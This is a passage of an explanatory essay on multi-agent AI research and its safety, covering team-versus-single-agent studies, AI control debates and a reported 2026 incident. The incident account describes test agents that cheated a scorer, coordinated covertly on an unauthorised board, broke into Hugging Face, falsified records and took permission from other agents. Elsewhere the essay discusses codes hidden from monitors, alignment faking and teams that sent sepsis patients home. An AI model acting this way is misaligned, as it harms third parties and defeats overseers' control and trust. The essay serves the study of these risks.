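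James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas predicted more broadly in 2026 that any explosion in machine intelligence will be plural, with many AIs and people specialising and combining as people do in a growing city. Their prediction is about society as a whole, so it could come true even if most individual research projects ran on a single agent.

### When a team does better than one agent

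*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them against each other. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a *decentralised* team, the agents discuss the problem among themselves. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and some discussion among the agents.

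The researchers, mostly from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 configurations. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. A team's conversations therefore used tokens that a single agent could spend on the problem.

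| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 17% | 28% |

On financial analysis, the centralised teams' success rate was 80.8% higher than the single agents'. One agent could study a company's official filings while another read news about regulation and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. On the planning tasks, all four kinds of team did worse than single agents, by 39% to 70%. These tasks came from a version of the game Minecraft, where making an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the object.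 A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed to be done separately.

Gains and losses nearly cancelled across the six sets of tasks, and the average change was −0.3%. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on web research and office tasks, but no kind of team did better than a single agent at repairing software. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

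Kim and colleagues also reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents did, and are not failure rates. Independent teams failed 63% of the time on average, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53% of the time. Error amplification did not clearly predict success by itself once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

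The most reliable pattern was that adding agents usually did not help when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. In a later check, this threshold correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. The peer-reviewed version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls it a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle. The office tasks are an exception, because single agents succeeded on 63% of them and decentralised teams on 66%.

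Conversation used up much of the teams' budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid team about 44. If each spread its 4,800 tokens evenly, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team about 110. The researchers' fitted curve implies 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave about 31 tokens per turn, or roughly one sentence. No scientific community works under such a limit, since a funder who supports a tenth laboratory normally pays for its equipment too. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to divide a small fixed budget, but much weaker evidence about what a hundred well-funded agents could do in a month. The distinction between parallel and sequential tasks should matter at any budget, as it did for the thieves who had to solve a safe's dials in order.

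### Thirty copies and one opinion

Another problem with a collective of copies is that they may all overlook the same thing, whereas in Kitcher's model ten chemists who use the same method each have a separate chance of success. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured shared errors on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, such as how much water flows under a bridge in a day. The study collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models.

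Suppose the true answer is 100 million litres and a model's answers fall between 8 and 12 million. Averaging more of them gives a better estimate of what the model tends to say, which is about 10 million, but the answer stays wrong by a factor of ten. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that most of the error was of this kind. Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. If *ρ* is this correlation and *N* the number of answers, the team is worth

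*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.591, which makes thirty of them worth about 1.65. Teams of thirty agents using the same model reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent answers with no shared bias would have reduced it by at least 74%.

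The researchers also tried the three kinds of diversity that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend, though they did not set out to test that proposal.

| How the agents differed | Effect on the team's error |
|---|---|
| More randomness in their output | Changed it by about 1% at most |
| Different instructions | Reduced it somewhat, but perhaps by chance |
| Different models of similar accuracy | Reduced it by 6.6% compared with each model's own teams |

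Using different models helped most, but none of the 4,928 mixtures was clearly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Discussion did not help much either. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the agents' answers by 93% but hardly changed the error they shared. The agents quickly settled on a wrong answer, which Singer and Garzino Demo hope diverse groups will avoid doing.

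The models were fairly small. Larger models know more, but they may not be more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when the models came from different companies.

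Averaging and voting are also only two ways to use a group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of legal questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 reached only 84.3%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models had only a few options to choose from. Still, someone who could reliably recognise a correct answer could have got much more from the 15 models than from the best one alone.

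Such a test is sometimes available in research, for example for formal proofs and AlphaEvolve's programs. A diverse group is most useful in these cases, because one member's unusual idea can win even if all the others would have voted against it. When the agents can rely only on one another's opinions, their shared misconceptions will probably determine which idea wins.

### A society of ten thousand agents

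Research City, which Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone built at the company Transformer Lab, is the most literal attempt so far to copy the institutions of science (*A Society of Researchers*, 2026). A few hundred of its about ten thousand agents are principal investigators, each with a lasting identity, a record of past work and a place in a laboratory. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, and the investigators decide whether to apply. Three AI judges score each proposal separately for method, value and boldness, and the best proposals receive computing time.

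Some investigators are mavericks who propose risky work, some are followers who extend existing results, and some are sceptics who try to replicate or refute others' findings. The first two roles come from Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, in which the mavericks' advantage disappeared once other researchers corrected the code. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture of roles is a first guess.

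The mayor asked the society to find better ways to do the initial training of language models, but did not suggest a method. The laboratories read the literature and converged on *growth*, which means building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from nothing. One laboratory reported a small gain, but its paper left open whether to count the computation used to train the small model. Another laboratory offered to rebuild the experiment with that computation included, and reported that growth could reach the same quality with about 30% less computation. Other laboratories tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor has announced funding to settle the matter.

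This looks a lot like science, including the argument about accounting. But nobody outside the company has reviewed the results, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with a single planner or an unorganised crowd of agents using the same amount of computing. They suspect that a planner would have had to know in advance that the accounting mattered. A good planner, though, might have noticed the question that the first laboratory's paper left open.

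The society is also less decentralised than one might expect of ten thousand researchers. Once an investigator wins a grant, it directs about a hundred agents through a fixed sequence of stages. This resembles human science, where a laboratory may be strictly organised even though nobody runs the whole field. The society avoids some of the problems of human science but has new ones. Writing a proposal takes an agent almost no effort, so one small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. In another project, an agent found a different laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results.

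AI companies are not known to organise their own research this way. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and we cannot tell from the figure whether the work resembled that of a community or of many separate assistants.

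### What pulls the parts together

Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but AI began to develop differently soon after he published his proposal. A single language model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Such a *foundation model* learns general skills from a huge amount of data, and developers then adapt it to many uses. Drexler acknowledged this in a 2023 review of his report and said it significantly weakened one of his arguments against general agents. He also pointed out that people still give general models limited roles, so a general model can provide a narrow service.

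Critics had expected something similar in 2019. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, thought that services would come first but that a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. He reasoned from image recognition and language processing, where systems trained as a whole had beaten systems that people had divided into parts. Another critic, Peter McCluskey, guessed that having to break the task of curing cancer into narrow goals and check each one might delay a cure by hours or by months, and a delay of months could tempt people to use a general agent instead.

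Ngo gave a more general reason to expect pressure towards a single system. Parts of an AI that are trained together adapt to one another and so work together more efficiently. He compared this to the human brain, and expected that one person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A collective is harder to train because it is difficult to tell which member was responsible for a result. An agent that starts to learn a useful skill may get in the others' way at first, which lowers everyone's reward and trains the agent to abandon the skill.

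The same rigidity is also a disadvantage. A group can change how its members share information much more easily than anyone can redesign a brain, and Ngo expects that a collective of AIs could reorganise itself this way. A research community that often faces new kinds of problems might value this flexibility more than efficiency.

Singer and Garzino Demo think that AI teams will avoid most of the harm that disagreement does to human teams, because differences in design do not cause personal friction. But AI agents can still fail to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes experiments in which researchers told models to maximise their group's revenue, and the models could help one another at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 still reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained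 nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved the results, so designers can at least reduce this problem.

Large groups also use a lot of computation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents developed applications together, each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. As groups grew beyond that size, both the tokens per agent and the total kept rising.

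A successful team of language models can produce the training data for single models that could replace it. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving* (2026), researchers had several models solve problems together and then trained each one on the group's output. The individual models improved by 8.0% on average, so a user could get some of the benefits of teamwork for the price of one model. But when the improved models worked together again, they did 14.9% better than the original teams, which gave people a new reason to use a team.

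A loosely connected group may also acquire a leader without anyone planning it. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a hidden way to exchange messages and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Asaria and colleagues, the agents divided the work into separate streams within days, and one of them came to play a key role in assigning tasks.

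### Why research might stay spread out

Hanson thinks people have often overestimated these pressures. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few enormous firms, he writes, but most economists today do not think that even unregulated firms would grow that large. He argues that innovation is rarely *lumpy*, meaning that progress usually comes from many small advances in different places rather than one huge advance in a single place. He therefore doubts that one AI project could suddenly improve itself enough to leave everyone else behind.

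Hanson applies a similar argument to tasks. Economists who study why firms grow often ask whether a firm should make something itself or buy it from another firm. A firm does better to make something itself if the work must be closely coordinated with its main decisions or would be hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He sees no good reason to expect AI to be an exception, and points out that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure.

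The results of Kim and colleagues fit this rule quite well. Each step of the planning game depended closely on the one before, so a single agent did better. The financial questions had parts that agents could investigate separately and summarise in a short report, so dividing them was worth the overhead. A research programme contains both kinds of work, so no single arrangement would suit all of it. One agent might develop a long proof by itself while fifty others tested possible drugs.

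Shah objects that the balance may change as AI improves. If a single agent can hold an entire project in memory, its developers have less reason to divide the project up. Experience with firms is only a rough guide, because a company cannot merge two employees into one person with the knowledge of both, whereas developers can train one model on the work of many. But a more capable agent may also take on larger projects, which may have more parts that can run at the same time.

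Hanson's argument is also compatible with a kind of concentration that would be hard to see from outside. Training a leading model is very expensive and running another copy is comparatively cheap, so hundreds of firms could sell specialised research services that all ran on the same three or four models. They would compete, publish and criticise one another as laboratories do, but many of them would still miss the same things. A funder who wanted more independent opinions would have to support models with different training, including some less accurate than the best one available.

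## Does spreading the search across many systems make it safer?

Fifty AI systems sharing a research project might be easier to supervise than one system doing all of it. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo compares a group of AIs with a single AI that can do as much intellectual work as the whole group. Otherwise, the group might look safer only because it was less able. By "safer" he means that a system has less of what makes people fear advanced AI, such as goals without limits or workings that nobody can follow. A commenter replied that perhaps only a few designs are safe at all, in which case a somewhat less driven AI may still be much too dangerous.

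### Can people read what the agents tell each other?

Members of a group have to communicate in a shared language, while the parts of a single AI may develop private signals as they train together. Human language also carries information much more slowly than thought. AIs could send each other data at any speed, so Ngo suggests restricting how much they send, which might make their conversations easier to follow. Drexler's open agency also relies on communication people can follow, since they can examine the plans and criticisms its systems exchange before choosing a plan.

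A restriction encourages agents to send the most important information first, but also to compress it. A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that a perfectly compressed message looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know how to expand it. If two engineers have agreed on a codebook, four letters can identify any one of 456,976 prepared sentences, and an inspector who sees "QXZB" learns nothing. Agents could also hide a code in messages that look ordinary. A developer could have another model reword each message before delivering it. This would break a code that depends on exact wording, but it might also introduce errors into a formula.

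### Small tasks and members who disagree

Each of Drexler's services has a limited task, so none of them needs to pursue the final result. But harmless parts can add up to a harmful plan. Suppose the people planning a town's bridge ask one service which landowners are blocking the route, a second which of those landowners are in debt, and a third to draft a letter to someone with money troubles. Each request has innocent uses, but the combination is close to blackmail. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt have shown that people can exploit this by dividing a harmful job between AI models that could not reliably do it alone. Someone who checked the combined plan might catch the problem, but she would have to understand the whole project, which nobody else needs to do when the work is divided.

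Ngo also expects a group to be less goal-directed than an equally capable single AI, because its members may want different things. Suppose a harmful plan needs twenty agents, each with a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. The chance that at least one agent refuses is 64% if they decide independently, but only 5% if they are copies that always make the same decision. A refusal also achieves very little if the other agents can carry on without the one that refused.

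Disagreement can also make a group more dangerous. Ngo gives the example of competition between companies, which has made humans a greater threat to chimpanzees even though hardly any company has an interest in harming them. He adds that groups are harder to train, so people might not know how to correct one that was becoming dangerous. He thought it was unclear whether developers should prefer a group or a single system if they used the same kind of training for both.

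### Does it matter where a plan comes from?

These hopes all concern how a group works internally, and Yudkowsky thinks that is the wrong place to start. A reader of his debate with Ngo tried to separate "outcome pumps", which reliably bring about some outcome, from systems that do so by predicting results and choosing among them. Yudkowsky asked the reader to forget the second category for now. "Understand the work before understanding the engines," he wrote. The work here is making an unlikely outcome happen despite obstacles. Soares had similarly located the danger in the plan, not in the thinking behind it. On this view, a plan that can achieve a hard outcome is dangerous to carry out, whether it came from one mind, a committee or a long series of accidents.

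The outcome itself must matter too. Another reader pointed out that a perfect Pac-Man player also brings about outcomes in the world but is harmless. The objection is about plans that have to overcome obstacles in the world people live in.

Suppose the town wants its bridge by next spring, and an unfavourable survey could delay it. One engineer working at her desk could think of hiding the survey. Forty contractors could also arrive at this plan by trying different tactics while a ministry kept hiring whoever finished on time. After a few years, most of the ministry's contractors might be hiding surveys, though it never asked them to. The objection covers this kind of harm well, because the danger comes from a test that rewards speed and does not check for honesty, and both searches use that test.

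Distributed search still has one safety advantage because it learns from what has already been tried. If a ministry learns from the bridges its contractors build, a few contractors have to hide surveys before the habit can spread, and an inspector has a chance to find those early cases. A system that searches internally, like an engineer working out a design in her head, may find a trick that nobody has tried, and it may work the first time.

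The objection is weaker when the harm comes from a system's resistance to correction. An outcome searcher usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, and it can act on that reason before anyone tries. Natural selection cannot act in advance. Bacteria have become resistant to many antibiotics because using a drug makes the strains that resist it more common, not because the bacteria foresaw the drug. A drawing of a bridge doesn't resist when the council cancels the project, although a thorough enough plan could include instructions to the builders for resisting cancellation.

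A system can therefore resist interference either because some part of it predicts the interference or because only the systems that survived earlier interference remain. Spreading the work over many planners removes neither cause. Relying on real trials instead of prediction, as evolution does, would remove the first cause, but a community of AI researchers would not have this advantage because it would be full of members who could foresee a shutdown.

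### Goals that nobody chose

A search without a planner can also produce planners. Evolution selected people's ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who look for ways to get food, status and company, and who use contraception. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this example to explain a danger in training AI. Training also keeps whatever scores well, which may be an *inner optimiser*, a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly a different one from the goal it was trained for. If such a system understood that it was in training, it might temporarily behave as its developers wanted so that training wouldn't change its goal.

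The same could happen in an outer loop that funds whichever research agents get the highest marks for their papers. The loop itself has no goal, but agents whose goal is high marks may do better in it than agents whose goal is to cure cancer. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart while the marks were accurate. They would behave differently once an agent found a way to raise its marks without doing better research.

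Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that human evolution is poor evidence for this danger. In his view, the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want is weak evidence about whether an AI will want what its training rewarded. Evolution could shape only people's genes, which set up the brain's rewards and its ways of learning. Each person then learned for decades without any correction from evolution, whereas AI training repeatedly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. Pope also argued that someone who loves ice cream is a new mind that learned from different food, not an ancestor's mind misapplying old lessons in a new place.

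Pope's objection is a good one for ordinary training, but it is weaker for distributed search. If an outer loop chooses among whole agents once a month, and the agents learn from their own notes and from one another in between, then most of the learning happens when the loop can't correct it, just as evolution can't correct what a person learns during their life. Pope thought that developers could repeat evolution's failure if they gave an inner learner far more power than the process meant to shape it and then left it unsupervised. But unlike evolution, the people who run an outer loop can read an agent's notes during the month and stop the agent.

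Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued more broadly in 2023 that AIs are subject to a kind of natural selection, because they differ from one another and companies copy the ones that sell and drop the ones that don't. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that deceive people and gain influence, even if nobody wants such AIs.

The equation for the meadow shows how this could work. Suppose customers renew 75% of their subscriptions to assistants that admit their mistakes and 90% of those to assistants that hide them. If the second type starts with 1% of the market, it will have about half after 25 rounds of renewal. This can happen without any customer preferring a dishonest assistant, as long as customers like assistants that seem to make fewer mistakes.

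In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that this is closer to domestication than to life in the wild. Blind selection favors selfishness, but people have bred dogs to be docile for thousands of years. Companies and customers can likewise choose obedient AIs, and competition may make them choose more carefully. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

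Breeders, however, can only select for traits they can observe. Biting is easy to notice in a dog, but an assistant that hides its mistakes well looks just like one that makes few. Domestication therefore helps most with traits that people can test for, and a distributed search that quickly produces many new agents leaves less time to test each one.

### Harm without a culprit

The overall outcome could still be bad even if every AI did what its owner wanted. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch used the term *robust agent-agnostic processes* for processes that continue in much the same way whoever takes part, because others replace anyone who drops out. In his main example, automated companies trade more and more with one another and gradually use up what people need to live. A manager who objected would only lose business to companies that carried on.

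*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about the economy, culture and government. These systems now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AIs did most of the work, people could no longer rely on wages to fund this spending. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

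Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if no AI seeks power or joins a conspiracy. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose to faster firms that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them. People might stay rich for a time through shares or government payments while their influence shrank, or AIs might eventually outbid them for land and energy. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not prevent this, because the designers face the same competitive pressure.

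*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while employers still needed people for many jobs, workers would keep much of their bargaining power. The argument also depends on AIs replacing people rather than just helping them. Still, it counts against the hope that a system is safe because no part of it pursues a dangerous goal, since it describes a route to disaster that doesn't require any part to pursue one.

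In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents that hire one another, none of which is generally intelligent alone. It might have no clear date of arrival, so they propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and watching for clusters that keep working closely together. If something went wrong, investigators would also face the "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contributed that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

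Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents in controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and from real financial systems, with people checking important outputs before they take effect. They also want several layers of defence, including safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation, and they say these layers work best if they fail for different reasons. Four independent layers that each miss one harmful act in ten would together miss one in 10,000. If all four relied on the same model and it missed the same acts each time, they would together still miss one in ten.

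### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were among tens of thousands that OpenAI was testing on their ability to exploit known software flaws. All of them were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Two accounts of what happened appeared on August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of these three researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AIs under control.

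Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this scorer. According to OpenAI, the scorer didn't check methods, so the attack didn't improve the agents' results.

The group formed without a plan. One agent asked for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined. Over the next few days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments made on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even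 a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

The board also let an agent that arrived on the third day pick up an aim that others had written down on the first. Yudkowsky had feared that notes could do this for forgetful agents. OpenAI thinks that agents often left the first messages of this kind as reminders to themselves, and that others then noticed them.

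Ngo hoped that people could read the messages, and this was partly true. Agents mostly wrote in abbreviated English, but the board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them pieces of files, and many messages made little sense out of context. The investigators had to use AI agents for most of the reading, which cost about $400,000. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified parts of those records, although the cases they saw were small, obvious experiments.

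OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for this test. It later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. In late May, a team at OpenAI had also noticed agents leaving messages, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. Readable messages would have been a safeguard if the monitors had been running and the right people had heard about the earlier warning.

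Disagreement among the agents did much less to stop the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Some refused and left, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted permission and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists this tendency to adopt goals from other agents among the causes of the incident. The agents customarily announced plans so that others could veto them, but one agent once allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

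Selection had probably encouraged some of this behaviour before the test began. During a training run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had then reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common, and OpenAI believes they began because it had trained agents to cooperate in other settings. OpenAI's developers were the breeders in Boudry and Friederich's comparison, but they were rewarding a trait they had not noticed.

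The incident is strong evidence that separate agents can combine without anyone's permission and do more harm together. It is weaker evidence about whether a group is more dangerous than a single AI of equal ability, because there was no such AI to compare it with. OpenAI had also removed some of its usual protections for the test. It later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems when given the instructions and software its customers use.

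It is also a poor test of how independent institutions would behave. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a single company had trained all of them. They shared its mistakes, had the same training in cooperation, and were working toward the same result from the same scorer. Forty laboratories with different owners would have different things to lose. One of them might warn the victim, sue the others or tell a newspaper, and it would still exist afterwards even if the others disapproved. When an agent left the message board, there was one fewer attacker, but hundreds remained. These differences would matter less if the laboratories all rented the same model.

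### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Experiments can provide the comparison that the incident lacks. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews the evidence on how successful teams are and, like Kim and colleagues, finds mixed results. Fewer researchers have also measured how teams behave.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, across twelve jobs. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. In ten of the jobs, the agents wrote a consulting proposal for a client whose aims invited bad conduct, such as a bank that wanted higher profits from its loans. The researchers based these ten on real cases in which American regulators took action against companies. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to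 decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams got better business results than the single agent but behaved worse. The researchers scored both results and conduct from 0 to 1. They judged the consultants' conduct against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and the software's by how much misinformation it recommended and how many sepsis cases it missed. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 for comparison.

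| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Conduct, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Conduct, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more of the consulting jobs, which raised their marks for conduct, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also preferred the conduct of the single agents. Some agents in the teams objected to their colleagues' plans, but the colleagues ignored the objectors' emails, then stopped writing to them and went ahead with the proposal without them. This corresponds to the case in the twenty-agent calculation where a refusal achieves very little.

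The business gains call for some caution. In the software tasks, a better score on one measure usually requires a worse score on the other, because treating more patients costs more money. A team that saves money by missing sepsis cases has made a different tradeoff and isn't more capable as a result. The gap also depended on the model. It almost vanished with Opus 4.5 on two of the three kinds of task, and Shen and colleagues mostly did not find it with two OpenAI models. However, one of those, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on conduct even as a single agent, and the other, GPT-5-mini, had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

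In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to test whether better models close the gap. Each software team had one manager and eight programmers. For the sepsis task, the teams had to write a program that would catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible because treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would reach 95%, and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

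Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of the sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than the share single agents caught. The test had 28 cases, so the program would have sent home about 17 more patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only five for the older Opus 4.1. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on another task.

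To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had an AI model read the records of each run. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the problem if they did notice. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, as when each bystander at an accident assumes that someone else has called an ambulance. The differences in behavior accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task. The explanation is less certain for the news task, where the differences consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

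This is a drawback of the feature that Drexler hoped would make services safe. If no part of a system pursues the overall result, no part has to resist when people interfere with it, but no part has to check whether the result kills patients either. A single agent that handles the whole problem can notice that its program sends sick people home, while a programmer who only has to write one file may never look at what the whole program does.

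Adding a group chat did not reliably help, and neither did adding reviewers, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole project and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. Teams that did this usually behaved about as well as a single agent. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, putting an agent from outside the normal chain of command in charge of ethics raised the team's score above the single agent's. A group can therefore behave better than one of its members alone, at least with some models and on some tasks.

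Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their teams were cooperative and had no reason to deceive the safety lead. The failures were also nearly the opposite of those at OpenAI, where agents on the message board left their tasks to help the group. The programmers in Srinivasan's teams stayed inside their assigned tasks and ignored harm outside them. Training agents to keep to their instructions should make them less likely to leave their tasks, but could make them more likely to ignore harm outside those tasks. Giving one agent authority over the rest also creates a reason to impersonate it, and at least one agent on the message board accepted permission from a stranger.
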